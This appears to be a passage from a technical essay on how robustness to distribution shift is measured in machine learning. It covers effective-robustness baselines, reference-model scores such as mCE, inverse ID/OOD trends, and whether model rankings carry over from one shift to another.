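Suppose the selecting network is right on 90% of the candidate photographs. A stronger model is right on all of those and on another 2%. Among the 10% that the first network missed, the stronger model gets one in five right, so its accuracy on the selected set is 20%. In general, if the selecting network has accuracy r and the stronger model has accuracy x, the result is

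(x − r)/(1 − r).

When the selecting network gets 90% of the candidates right (r = 90%), each extra point of accuracy on the candidates adds 10 points on the selected set. A weaker model that is right only where the selecting network is right scores zero on the selected set.

Real models follow a similar pattern. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, where chance is 0.5% because there are 200 classes. Among the most accurate models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy, a feature they call a knee.

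They therefore fitted the baseline in two pieces, one on each side of the bend. A single line would pass above the models near the bend and below those at either end, so the strongest models would appear to have effective robustness simply because they are accurate.

The two-piece baseline fits better, but its upper part is so steep that a small error in ID accuracy causes a large error in ρ. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 images per class, or 10,000 for these 200 classes. At 92% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on ID accuracy is about half a point. If the baseline rises by 8 points for each point of ID accuracy, that margin alone adds about 4 points of uncertainty to ρ, which is more than most values of ρ reported on ImageNet-V2.

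These are good reasons to leave ImageNet-A out of an average over several shifts, or at least to report it separately. Shi and colleagues do not include it among their four shifts from ImageNet, and their method, which fits a plane on the logit scale, cannot represent a knee. Radford and colleagues included it in the seven-shift average on which CLIP did so well.

### A classifier made from an image generator

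Two models can be equally accurate on the candidate photographs and get very different scores on the selected ones. Suppose the selecting network misses 10 photographs out of 100, and models G and H also miss 10 each. G misses eight of the selecting network's 10, so it scores 20% on the selected set. H misses only four of them and scores 60%. If G and H also have the same ID accuracy, their values of ρ differ by 40 points only because H shares fewer mistakes with the selecting network.

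This may explain an unusual result from Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise from them. The researchers turned one into a classifier without further training:

1. They added random noise to a test image.
2. For each possible class, they had the model predict the noise on the assumption that the image belonged to that class.
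3. They repeated this with different noise and chose the class with the smallest average error.

The comparison with ordinary classifiers used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. It had an effective robustness of 15 to 25 points on ImageNet-A but showed no improvement on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. The table gives accuracies for the 512×512-pixel version of the diffusion model and for some of the other models, including vision transformers (ViT).

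| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.8% | 1.9% | 61.0% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 4.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9% | 11.9% | 64.4% | 32.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4% | 16.7% | 67.5% | 36.8% |
| Diffusion classifier | 79.1% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 33.9% |

Li and colleagues believe their classifier is the first to achieve significant effective robustness without extra training data. They suggest that it may do well on ImageNet-A because its predictions are less correlated with those of the ResNet-50 used to select the images.

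The other models in the table support that suggestion. ResNet-101 and ViT-L/32 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but ViT-L/32 scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-A, 1 point lower on ImageNet-V2 and 7 points lower on ObjectNet. ViT-L/32 is a transformer, a very different design from a ResNet, so its mistakes probably overlap less with ResNet-50's than ResNet-101's do. The diffusion classifier shows the same pattern more strongly.

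The smaller, 256-pixel version of the diffusion classifier had 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 20.0% on ImageNet-A. Its ImageNet-A accuracy is about 15 points above ResNet-101's but only 8 above ViT-L/32's, so its lead depends on the kind of ordinary model it is compared with. Some of the lead may still reflect a real strength on difficult photographs. Researchers could test this by using a transformer or a diffusion classifier to select a new set of photographs and checking whether the ranking changes.

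### Photographs that mislead CLIP

CLIP also makes mistakes unlike those of ImageNet classifiers, so selection by a ResNet-50 may have favoured it too. In 2024, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called CounterAnimal that uses CLIP as the reference. They grouped photographs of each kind of animal by background, then chose pairs of groups where a CLIP model was much less accurate on one than on the other. Other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, also did worse on the harder backgrounds. The change of background affected ImageNet classifiers much less.

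The result reverses the usual comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models, but the selection makes this outcome likely. Choosing backgrounds on which one CLIP model fails will tend to make similar models look fragile, just as choosing photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies makes other ResNets look fragile. The stronger finding is that CLIP models not used in the selection share the weakness. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models rely on backgrounds, but it doesn't show whether they are less robust than ImageNet classifiers in general. A fairer comparison would choose photographs without using either kind of model, or use equal numbers chosen with each.

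### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

The formula for the score can also include a reference model. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its 15 corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To make errors comparable across corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each one by the error of AlexNet, a much older network.

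Let E(f, c, s) be the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, c, s) / Σ E(AlexNet, c, s),

with both sums taken over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 and SqueezeNet, a small network, scores 104.4.

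A model can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a second score that subtracts each model's error on clean images, E_clean:

relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, c, s) − E_clean(f)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E_clean(AlexNet)].

Networks had improved a great deal between AlexNet and ResNet as measured by mCE, but robustness itself had, if anything, declined as measured by the relative score. The relative score is based on the drop in accuracy, so it favours weak models, as other rankings by drop do. It is also unstable if AlexNet loses very little accuracy on some corruption, because the denominator is then close to zero and that corruption can dominate the average.

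The AlexNet figures can differ between papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and it states which AlexNet figures it used. It also reports the plain average error, which needs no reference model.

### When a different reference changes the order

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one with 100% error. The choice of baseline can't change how models rank on a single corruption, because every model's error is divided by the same number, but it can change how they rank on the average across corruptions.

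In this example, P and Q are the models under study, and the figures are error rates averaged over the five severities.

| | Noise | Fog | Mean ratio with reference 1 | Mean ratio with reference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 30% | 0.633 | 0.750 |
| Model Q | 45% | 40% | 0.650 | 0.708 |
| Reference 1 | 90% | 50% | 1 | |
| Reference 2 | 60% | 60% | | 1 |

P ranks first with reference 1, and Q ranks first with reference 2. Reference 1 has a 90% error on noise, and dividing by it shrinks Q's 15-point advantage there. In effect, the score weights each corruption by one divided by the reference's error on it, so the corruptions that the reference handles best count most. P ranks first whenever the reference's error on noise is more than 1.5 times its error on fog.

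Such reversals require models with different strengths and references with different weaknesses. Among the seven networks for which Hendrycks and Dietterich give detailed results, the ranking is the same whichever network is the reference, mostly because the better networks are better on nearly every corruption. We can recompute the ranking for each reference because dividing one network's CE by another's cancels AlexNet's errors.

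Averaging the ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, would remove the problem, because the reference then contributes the same factor to every model's score and can't affect the order. P and Q tie whichever reference is used, because 60 × 30 equals 45 × 40. But a very low error on one corruption can outweigh poor results on the others.

### Two references and two rankings in trajectory prediction

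The choice of reference is explicit in Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*. They study programs that predict the paths of road users for self-driving cars. They divided about 45,000 recorded traffic scenarios in three ways, each time holding out an unusual part as the shifted data:

- **BackgroundAgents** holds out scenes with the most road users who don't affect the car, and removes those road users from the test scenes.
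- **EgoSafeShift** holds out the scenes with the highest safety risk to the car.
- **Environments** holds out scenes with distinctive road layouts, mainly long, straight roads.

The "quality" and "stability" scores both divide a reference's error by the model's error on each of five error measures, so a ratio above 1 means that the model had the lower error. Each score takes the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and shifted data, then averages over the error measures and the three shifts. For "quality", the reference is a simple network whose only input is the car's own past movement. For "stability", it is the evaluated model itself, trained and tested on a random split of the scenarios.

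The table gives the two scores, averaged over the three shifts from the published results.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple network | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The quality and stability scores put eight of the ten pairs of models in opposite orders. Navarro and colleagues infer that the two scores capture different aspects of robustness. However, much of the disagreement comes from Environments, where the simple network had a stability of 1.19. A network that only extends the car's past path may do well on straight roads because they are easy for it, rather than because it resists a shift. Without Environments, the simple network falls from first to fourth in stability, and the two rankings disagree on only three pairs.

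The stability score compares each model with itself, so it favours models with little accuracy to lose. The quality score favours models that are accurate everywhere. A fitted baseline compares a model with ordinary models that have the same accuracy on familiar data, which neither score does.

Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a reference is hard. A model that assumes constant speed and direction is easy to understand, but it predicts so poorly that differences between good models are less informative. A trained network is a more demanding reference, but a ratio to its errors is harder to interpret.

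### Three scores for sensor faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares scores that use a reference model, a fitted baseline or neither. It tests seven forecasting models on data from air quality, wind power, an electricity transformer and road traffic. Eight simulated faults, such as noise, drift and missing readings, alter the models' inputs but not the values they have to predict.

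Their main score is a model's error under a fault divided by its own error on clean data, taken for the fault where this ratio is largest. A value of 2 means that the worst fault doubles the error. They also computed two alternatives, both averaged over the faults:

- **mCE** uses SeasonalNaive as its reference, a simple forecaster that repeats the latest value or the last day's values.
- **Effective robustness** comes from a line fitted to the logarithms of the clean and faulty errors. It is the predicted error minus the actual error, so positive values are still better.

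The table shows which model comes first on each score.

| Dataset | Worst-fault ratio | mCE | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | TSMixer | GRU | TSMixer |
| Wind power | GRU | GRU | GRU |
| Transformer | GRU | DLinear | GRU |
| Road traffic | DLinear | PatchTST | GRU |

mCE and effective robustness name different leaders on three of the four datasets. On the transformer data, GRU has the best effective robustness but the highest clean error of all seven models, 0.664 compared with DLinear's 0.438. Its average error under faults is also higher, at 0.679 compared with 0.490. GRU loses little when sensors fail, but DLinear still makes better forecasts.

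Windmann and colleagues argue that a score for comparing models should not depend on an outside reference or on a line fitted to so few models. The traffic data justify their concern about the line. SeasonalNaive's clean error is 1.27, while the other six models range from 0.45 to 0.73. Refitting the line to the published errors without SeasonalNaive lowers the slope from about 0.84 to 0.60, moves ModernTCN into first place, and reduces GRU's effective robustness from 0.045 to almost zero. With only seven models, one simple forecaster at the edge of the range can affect a fitted baseline as much as a chosen reference affects mCE.

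Their own ratio avoids both problems, but it uses each model's clean error as the reference, so a change that improves clean forecasts more than faulty ones counts as a loss of robustness. For example, the normalisation method RevIN reduced average error on the transformer data, both with and without faults, but raised the worst-fault ratio. Error under the worst fault also rose slightly, so the higher ratio was not entirely misleading. A change that raises clean and faulty errors by the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged but worsens mCE. Windmann and colleagues therefore report clean error and worst-fault error beside the ratio.

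### Human accuracy and the line y = x

People can also serve as the reference. A fitted baseline shows what ordinary models achieve, but not how much of the remaining drop in accuracy a better model could avoid. Taori and colleagues use the line y = x, where OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy, as the ideal. They reason that an ideal classifier should have no substantial gap between the two, because people have checked the labels of the natural test sets in the study. They also cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

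Ordinary models lose 11 to 14 points between the same two test sets. If people lose almost nothing, the new photographs can't be much harder in every sense, and most of the models' drop is avoidable in principle. Engstrom and colleagues found that crowd workers accepted the labels of ImageNet-V2 less often, which seems to conflict with this. But judging whether a picture fits a given label is a different task from choosing the right label, and a less typical picture of a dog may still be easy for a person to name.

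With y = x as the target, we can express effective robustness as the share of the expected gap that a model closes, ρ/(x − β(x)). On ImageNet-V2, the baseline predicted a loss of 8.6 points for NoisyStudent, and its ρ was +1.1, so it closed about 13% of the gap. This share gives a better idea than ρ alone of how far the model remains from the target.

The line y = x is less suitable for ranking models, because distance from it is just the drop in accuracy. It is also the wrong target for some test sets, even when their labels are correct. On the version of ImageNet-V2 made from the most widely accepted photographs, the average model was already above the line because the photographs were easier, so reaching it there is no achievement. Wrong labels make the line harder to reach. If 5% of the labels in a shifted test set are wrong, a classifier that names every object correctly scores only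 95%. Taori and colleagues note that another researcher found possible label problems in ObjectNet, although a large drop remained after he took them into account.

Human accuracy has to be measured separately for each shift, since the result for ImageNet-V2 is little help in estimating accuracy on ImageNet-A or sketches. It also depends on who takes part and how well they know the classes, some of which are specific dog breeds. Human accuracy is not always an upper limit. On the artificial distortions of *LAION-C*, the best models matched or beat the best human participant in most conditions, so a model could reach the human level there and still have room to improve.

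## Shifts on which no single baseline fits

On some shifts, ordinary models with the same ID accuracy have very different OOD accuracies, so ID accuracy can't be used to predict OOD accuracy reliably. Least squares still fits a line and every model still gets a score, but ordinary models can score far above or below zero, so a high score no longer shows that a model is unusually robust.

An example is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images on which Miller and colleagues found no precise line. Models must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images and that stains and photographs its slides differently. Ordinary models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so any baseline's prediction at that ID accuracy is far off for some of them. A new technique with a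 ρ of +15 points would be remarkable on ImageNet-V2 but could easily be ordinary here.

The worse the baseline fits, the more closely effective robustness follows OOD accuracy. Among the baseline models, the correlation between the residual and OOD accuracy, both on the scale of the fit, is √(1 − R²). On ImageNet-V2, where R² is 0.996, the correlation is 0.06, so the residual is almost unrelated to OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, where R² is 0.40, the correlation is 0.77, so ranking models by effective robustness is fairly similar to ranking them by OOD accuracy.

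A weak correlation also flattens the line. The least-squares slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread in OOD accuracy to the spread in ID accuracy. An R² of 0.40 means a correlation of 0.63, so the slope is 37% lower than it would be with the same spreads and a perfect fit. A flatter baseline favours models with high ID accuracy, so a model's score depends partly on how badly the line fits.

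### From tight lines to scattered points

Miller and colleagues' results range from nearly perfect lines to almost no relationship. The table adds the cases that earlier sections left out.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10, a similar set of images | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
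| iWildCam, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17, models trained from scratch | 0.40 |
| Camelyon17, pretrained models | 0.05 |

The paper counts iWildCam among the precise trends, but the models trained from scratch are more scattered than that label suggests. Measurement noise may explain part of their scatter, since nearly all of the models in one comparison had error bars that touched the line.

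Miller and colleagues tested possible causes of the scatter on Camelyon17. Averaging ten training runs of each model left R² at 0.39, so random variation between runs is not enough to explain the scatter. Stopping each run when accuracy on held-out ID images was highest, then averaging, raised R² to 0.77. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining, also gave 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging. But all the models trained that way had high ID accuracy, and models with lower ID accuracy might not follow the same line.

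Another possible cause is that the test images are too alike. Camelyon17 comes from only 50 slides, ten of them from the hospital in the shifted test set, and patches from one slide resemble each other. To see whether this could matter, the team built test sets of 10,000 airplanes and cats by repeatedly altering a few original images. Despite their size, these sets gave a very poor fit with one or two originals per class. The fit was much better with 100 or more, with R² rising from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set did much less harm, with an R² of 0.89 for only two originals per class.

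A reference test set can also be misleading if its images are too similar to the training images. An early version of iWildCam randomly assigned photographs from the same cameras to the training and ID test sets. Cameras often take pictures in bursts, so a test image could show the same animal as a training image taken seconds earlier. All the fine-tuned models had high ID accuracy, but their OOD results varied widely, so the points formed a nearly vertical line. A later version split the photographs by date and gave a much clearer trend. Both versions measured OOD performance in the same way, on unseen cameras.

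On synthetically corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, whether the linear trend holds can depend on the kind of corruption. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) sorted corruptions by spatial frequency. A low-frequency corruption, such as a change in brightness, alters large areas smoothly, while high-frequency noise changes from one pixel to the next. They tested networks they had pruned by removing 50% to 95% of the weights. The linear trend held for low-frequency corruptions but broke down for pixelation and for two kinds of noise. With one family of pruning methods, more accurate models could do worse on noisy images. No model property they measured, including ID accuracy, was consistently the best predictor of OOD accuracy.

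Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, checked how general the lines are. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures, and compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of image datasets. They found four typical patterns:

- **A rising line**, as on ImageNet-V2. This occurred on only some of the pairs.
- **A vertical line.** Models have almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but different OOD accuracies. The slope of a baseline is then close to arbitrary.
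- **A horizontal line near zero OOD accuracy.** Nothing the models learned carries over, so every model has a ρ near zero.
- **No clear trend.**

They never saw a falling line, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy was still a good way to maximise OOD accuracy.

### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) dispute that conclusion in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. A falling line can arise from a spurious feature, which predicts the right class in the training data but misleads in the shifted data.

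Suppose a model recognises the object itself on some images, with 80% accuracy, and goes by the background on a share q of them. The background matches the right class on 90% of ID images but only 30% of shifted ones. The model's accuracies are then

ID accuracy = 80% + 10q points, OOD accuracy = 80% − 50q points.

A model that ignores the background has 80% accuracy on both the ID and OOD test sets. A model that uses the background for half the images has 85% ID accuracy and 55% OOD accuracy. Training for ID accuracy favors the second model. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, in which adding a spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature changes enough under the shift.

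Effective robustness works badly here even though the fit is perfect. If the baseline models differ only in q, they all lie on a falling line, so they all have a ρ of zero on the scale of the fit. This includes the model that ignores the background, even though it is right on 25 more images in every hundred. Relative robustness shows the difference, since switching from the second model to the first gives a τ of +25 points.

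The main experiment used Camelyon17 and ten copies of one network, which the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. For each copy, the team retrained only the final layer, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. The team then repeated each run with a method that trains 24 classifiers together and penalises them for relying on the same features.

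Among the ordinary classifiers from one network, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. These classifiers covered a narrow range of ID accuracies, and the pattern was sometimes visible only on close inspection. The penalised classifiers covered a much wider range and showed the pattern clearly. In several cases OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. This is a more serious loss than the one Andreassen and colleagues saw during fine-tuning, where effective robustness shrank but OOD accuracy kept rising.

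Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed falling lines because of the models they chose. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines disappeared and a vertical line remained, like one of Wenzel and colleagues' patterns. A study that keeps only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy can miss a trade-off in the same way, because it discards the models that would show it.

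The clearest evidence on Camelyon17 comes from classifiers trained with an unusual penalty, and few researchers would include such classifiers among ordinary baseline models. However, the team found inverse correlations without that penalty on four of five other datasets. On a set of research papers from different years, and on Waterbirds, where the type of bird is correlated with the background, the training stage with the best ID accuracy often did not have the best OOD accuracy. The team says it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are.

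### Curves between subpopulations

Some relationships between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy under shift are precise but nonlinear. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) studies shifts that change only the proportions of groups already in the training data. For example, if most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, then outdoor cats and indoor dogs form a minority.

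They trained 500 models on each of several datasets. A typical training set was 90% majority and 10% minority, and the shifted test set was half and half. If M and m are a model's accuracies on the two groups, then

ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m, OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

ID accuracy is therefore a poor measure of accuracy on the minority, which makes up half of the shifted data. When the researchers plotted minority accuracy (m) against majority accuracy (M), the models lay close to a crescent-shaped curve. Where the training data contained a spurious correlation, part of the curve could slope downward, so that models with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy. Further along the curve, both accuracies rose together.

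The table compares three invented models on such a curve with a baseline that is straight on the logit scale and passes through the first and last models.

| | Model J | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Minority accuracy | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| ID accuracy | 78% | 86% | 92.5% |
| OOD accuracy | 70% | 70% | 82.5% |
| OOD accuracy predicted by the line | 70% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
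| ρ | 0 | −6.1 points | 0 |

K could be an ordinary model. Its score is negative because the line cuts across a bend in the curve, and any other model with about 86% ID accuracy would have the same problem.

To test the cause, Liang and colleagues used 10,000 pictures of birds, planes, cars and horses. The task was to distinguish things that fly from things on land, and the spurious feature was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. They fixed the total number of pictures, the two classes, and the numbers of vehicles and animals, and varied only how strongly class and feature were correlated. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger. It also appeared with networks trained from scratch and with three training methods designed for distribution shifts.

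Rescaling the accuracies straightened the relationship only on the datasets without spurious correlations. On the others, a more flexible baseline could fit the curve, as the two-piece baseline for ImageNet-A does, and this would remove K's artificial penalty. It would not help on Camelyon17, where models with the same ID accuracy get such different results that no function of ID accuracy can predict them.

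### Memorised label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when models fit these labels exactly and the data contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.

The first experiment used coloured handwritten digits, labelled by whether they were below 5. Colour was correlated with the label, but less strongly in the OOD test set than in the training data. The networks trained until they made no errors on the training data. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but moved in opposite directions when there was more.

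The second experiment used satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. The team fine-tuned more than 400 networks, some of them with label noise added with probability 0.5. The relationship was inverse for networks that fitted all the noisy labels and positive for those trained on clean labels. It was also positive, but weaker, for networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

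This happens because useful features do not predict which labels are wrong. To reproduce a wrong label, the model has to use irrelevant details of that example, so it gives weight to nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on ID data, but if the shift moves many nuisance features in an unfavourable direction, their small effects add up and make a correct prediction wrong.

For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues derive a lower limit on the damage. Suppose the classifier uses n nuisance features, with weights between τ₀ and M₀ in size, and the shift moves each feature independently with spread σ. Let γ measure how far the average shift pushes against the weights, and let C be the largest margin by which the classifier assigns any input to the positive class. If C is less than nτ₀γ, the shift turns such an input into a negative one with probability at least

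1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(τ₀γ − C/n)² / (2σ²M₀²).

With τ₀ = 0.1, M₀ = 0.2, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the limit is 68% for 100 nuisance features and 98% for 200.

More training data does not always improve OOD accuracy. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets raised ID accuracy whether or not labels were noisy. With noisy labels, however, they lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used the irrelevant features to fit the additional wrong labels.

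These experiments identify a possible cause but don't show how often it operates. The researchers added both the noise and the spurious correlations themselves, and a noise probability of 0.5 is very high. They also found that spurious correlations alone did not reverse the relationship in their datasets, while Teney and colleagues found reversals without adding any label noise. Both results can hold because the outcome depends on how much the models vary in their use of the spurious feature and how misleading that feature is under the shift. The experiments still give someone fitting a baseline a reason to check whether models memorised their training labels before pooling them with models whose training stopped early.

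### What a strong line can hide

Models may rely on spurious features even when their accuracies fit a line closely. In the earlier example with backgrounds, suppose the background still matches the right class on 85% of the shifted images. The model that ignores the background has 80% accuracy on both sets, while the one that uses it for half the images has 85% ID accuracy and 82.5% OOD accuracy. Relying on the background now raises accuracy on both sets, so a test set like this gives higher scores to models that a test of spurious correlations should score lower.

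Teney and colleagues relate the pattern of results to the size of the shift. Mild shifts, such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, give rising lines because most useful features remain useful. Larger shifts can give scattered or falling patterns. They found some support in earlier language experiments, where three test sets with severe shifts had inverse correlations and question-answering sets with milder shifts had positive ones. A tight rising line therefore means either that spurious features still work on the shifted data or that all the models depend on them to a similar degree. In both cases, a high ρ is weak evidence that a model has avoided those features.

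Average accuracy can also hide a subset on which the trend reverses. Suppose 90% of a shifted test set consists of ordinary images, on which accuracy rises from 70% to 80% as ID accuracy goes from 80% to 90%. On the other 10%, accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 69% to 76%, and the models could lie almost exactly on a line. A model with 90% ID accuracy that kept 60% accuracy on the difficult images would have a ρ of only +2 points, although it did 20 points better on those images than other models with the same ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues cite an earlier study that found such a subset of CIFAR-10. Classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse on this subset, now called CIFAR-10-Neg.

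#### A line made by models that stopped working

A strong line can also come from models that have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether working adults in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, using data from five states and Puerto Rico. They trained each model twice with the same settings, once on the original table and once on text embeddings. To make an embedding, they wrote each row as a sentence and had a language model convert it into 4,096 numbers.

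Across 4,615 configurations, models trained on embeddings often collapsed, meaning they predicted the same answer for everyone. A collapsed model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right. Models that collapse to the same answer therefore have the same ID accuracy and the same OOD accuracy, so they fall on a single point in the plot.

Collapsed models that all fall on one point can be enough to create a linear trend. Suppose half of the models work, with ID accuracies around 78% and OOD accuracies around 74%, which vary independently with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The other half have collapsed, and each has 60% ID accuracy and 65% OOD accuracy. A line fitted to all the models has an R² of 0.97, yet ID accuracy doesn't predict OOD accuracy among the models that work. Mattioli and colleagues report that collapse inflated the correlation in their data.

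Collapsed models can even look robust. If 60% of people in the training region and 90% in another earn less than $50,000, a model that always predicts less than $50,000 has 60% ID accuracy and 90% OOD accuracy. Counting how often each model gives each answer is enough to detect the collapse. Mattioli and colleagues also plot macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes and stays below 0.5 if a model always gives the same answer in a two-class task.

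### Estimating the line without labels

Fitting a baseline normally requires labelled examples from the shifted data, which can be expensive to collect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that uses unlabelled ones. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so nobody needs to know the right answers to measure it. The method works as follows:

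1. Measure the agreement of many pairs of neural networks on ID data and on shifted data.
2. Rescale the agreements and fit a line that predicts OOD agreement from ID agreement.
3. If the pairs lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept as the slope and intercept of the line for accuracy.
4. Predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, which still requires labelled ID data.

This works because, on shifts where accuracies lie on a line, agreements tend to lie on a line with about the same slope and intercept. If the agreements are scattered, a baseline for accuracy would probably fit badly too.

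The method can supply β but not ρ, because measuring a model's actual OOD accuracy still requires labels. If we used the predicted accuracy instead, ρ would be zero for every model.

Agreement can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Two models that each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 68% of the questions if their mistakes are independent. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every question, though neither is any more accurate. Liang and colleagues found this problem on their datasets with spurious correlations. Models that had learned the same spurious feature made similar mistakes, and the curve for agreement lay above the curve for accuracy, so using agreement to predict OOD accuracy would have overestimated it. On the datasets without spurious correlations, the two curves almost coincided.

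A good fit among agreements cannot rule out an error that the models share. In an extreme case, two collapsed models that always give the same answer would agree completely on any data. The method therefore needs the same check on the models' answers as an ordinary baseline does.

### Whether a ranking carries over to another shift

Even where a baseline fits, a model that is robust to one shift may not be robust to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, two standard datasets, and tested them on seven other datasets.

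The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

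OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, and OLMo2 by 20 on PAWS. The difference in ID accuracy cannot explain both. OPT ranks first on SciTail against any rising baseline, because it has lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy. OLMo2 ranks first on PAWS unless the baseline's slope on the logit scale exceeds about 1.2.

In their main analysis, Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at several stages of fine-tuning. For each shifted test set, they fitted a curve that predicted the model's accuracy on that set from its ID accuracy, and took the residuals. They then calculated the correlation between the residuals on every pair of shifted test sets. A positive correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one set, it tends to do so on the other.

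The correlations showed no general pattern. Some pairs of test sets were positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were not more consistent. Part of this inconsistency is probably noise, because several models were close to chance on WNLI and PAWS, where their residuals contain little information about what they learned. The analysis also compares stages of one model, while an effective-robustness ranking usually compares different models. Still, the analysis gives no support for assuming that an unusually good result on one shifted test set will be repeated on another.

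Wenzel and colleagues compared different models and got slightly more encouraging results. Of the measures available from ID data, ID accuracy best predicted OOD accuracy. Accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task predicted OOD accuracy even better, and added information that ID accuracy did not contain. Averaging over several datasets may have helped, since it reduces the influence of any one of them.

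On dataset pairs with a vertical line, the ranking of models by OOD accuracy seemed to change largely at random from one pair to the next. Other relationships changed direction between tasks. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, correlated strongly and positively with OOD accuracy on one set of wildlife photographs, but strongly and negatively on satellite images. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images predicted OOD accuracy better for shifts from drawings or simulations to real photographs than for shifts in the other direction. A developer who expects a particular kind of shift will therefore learn more from test sets with similar shifts than from a high average over unrelated ones.
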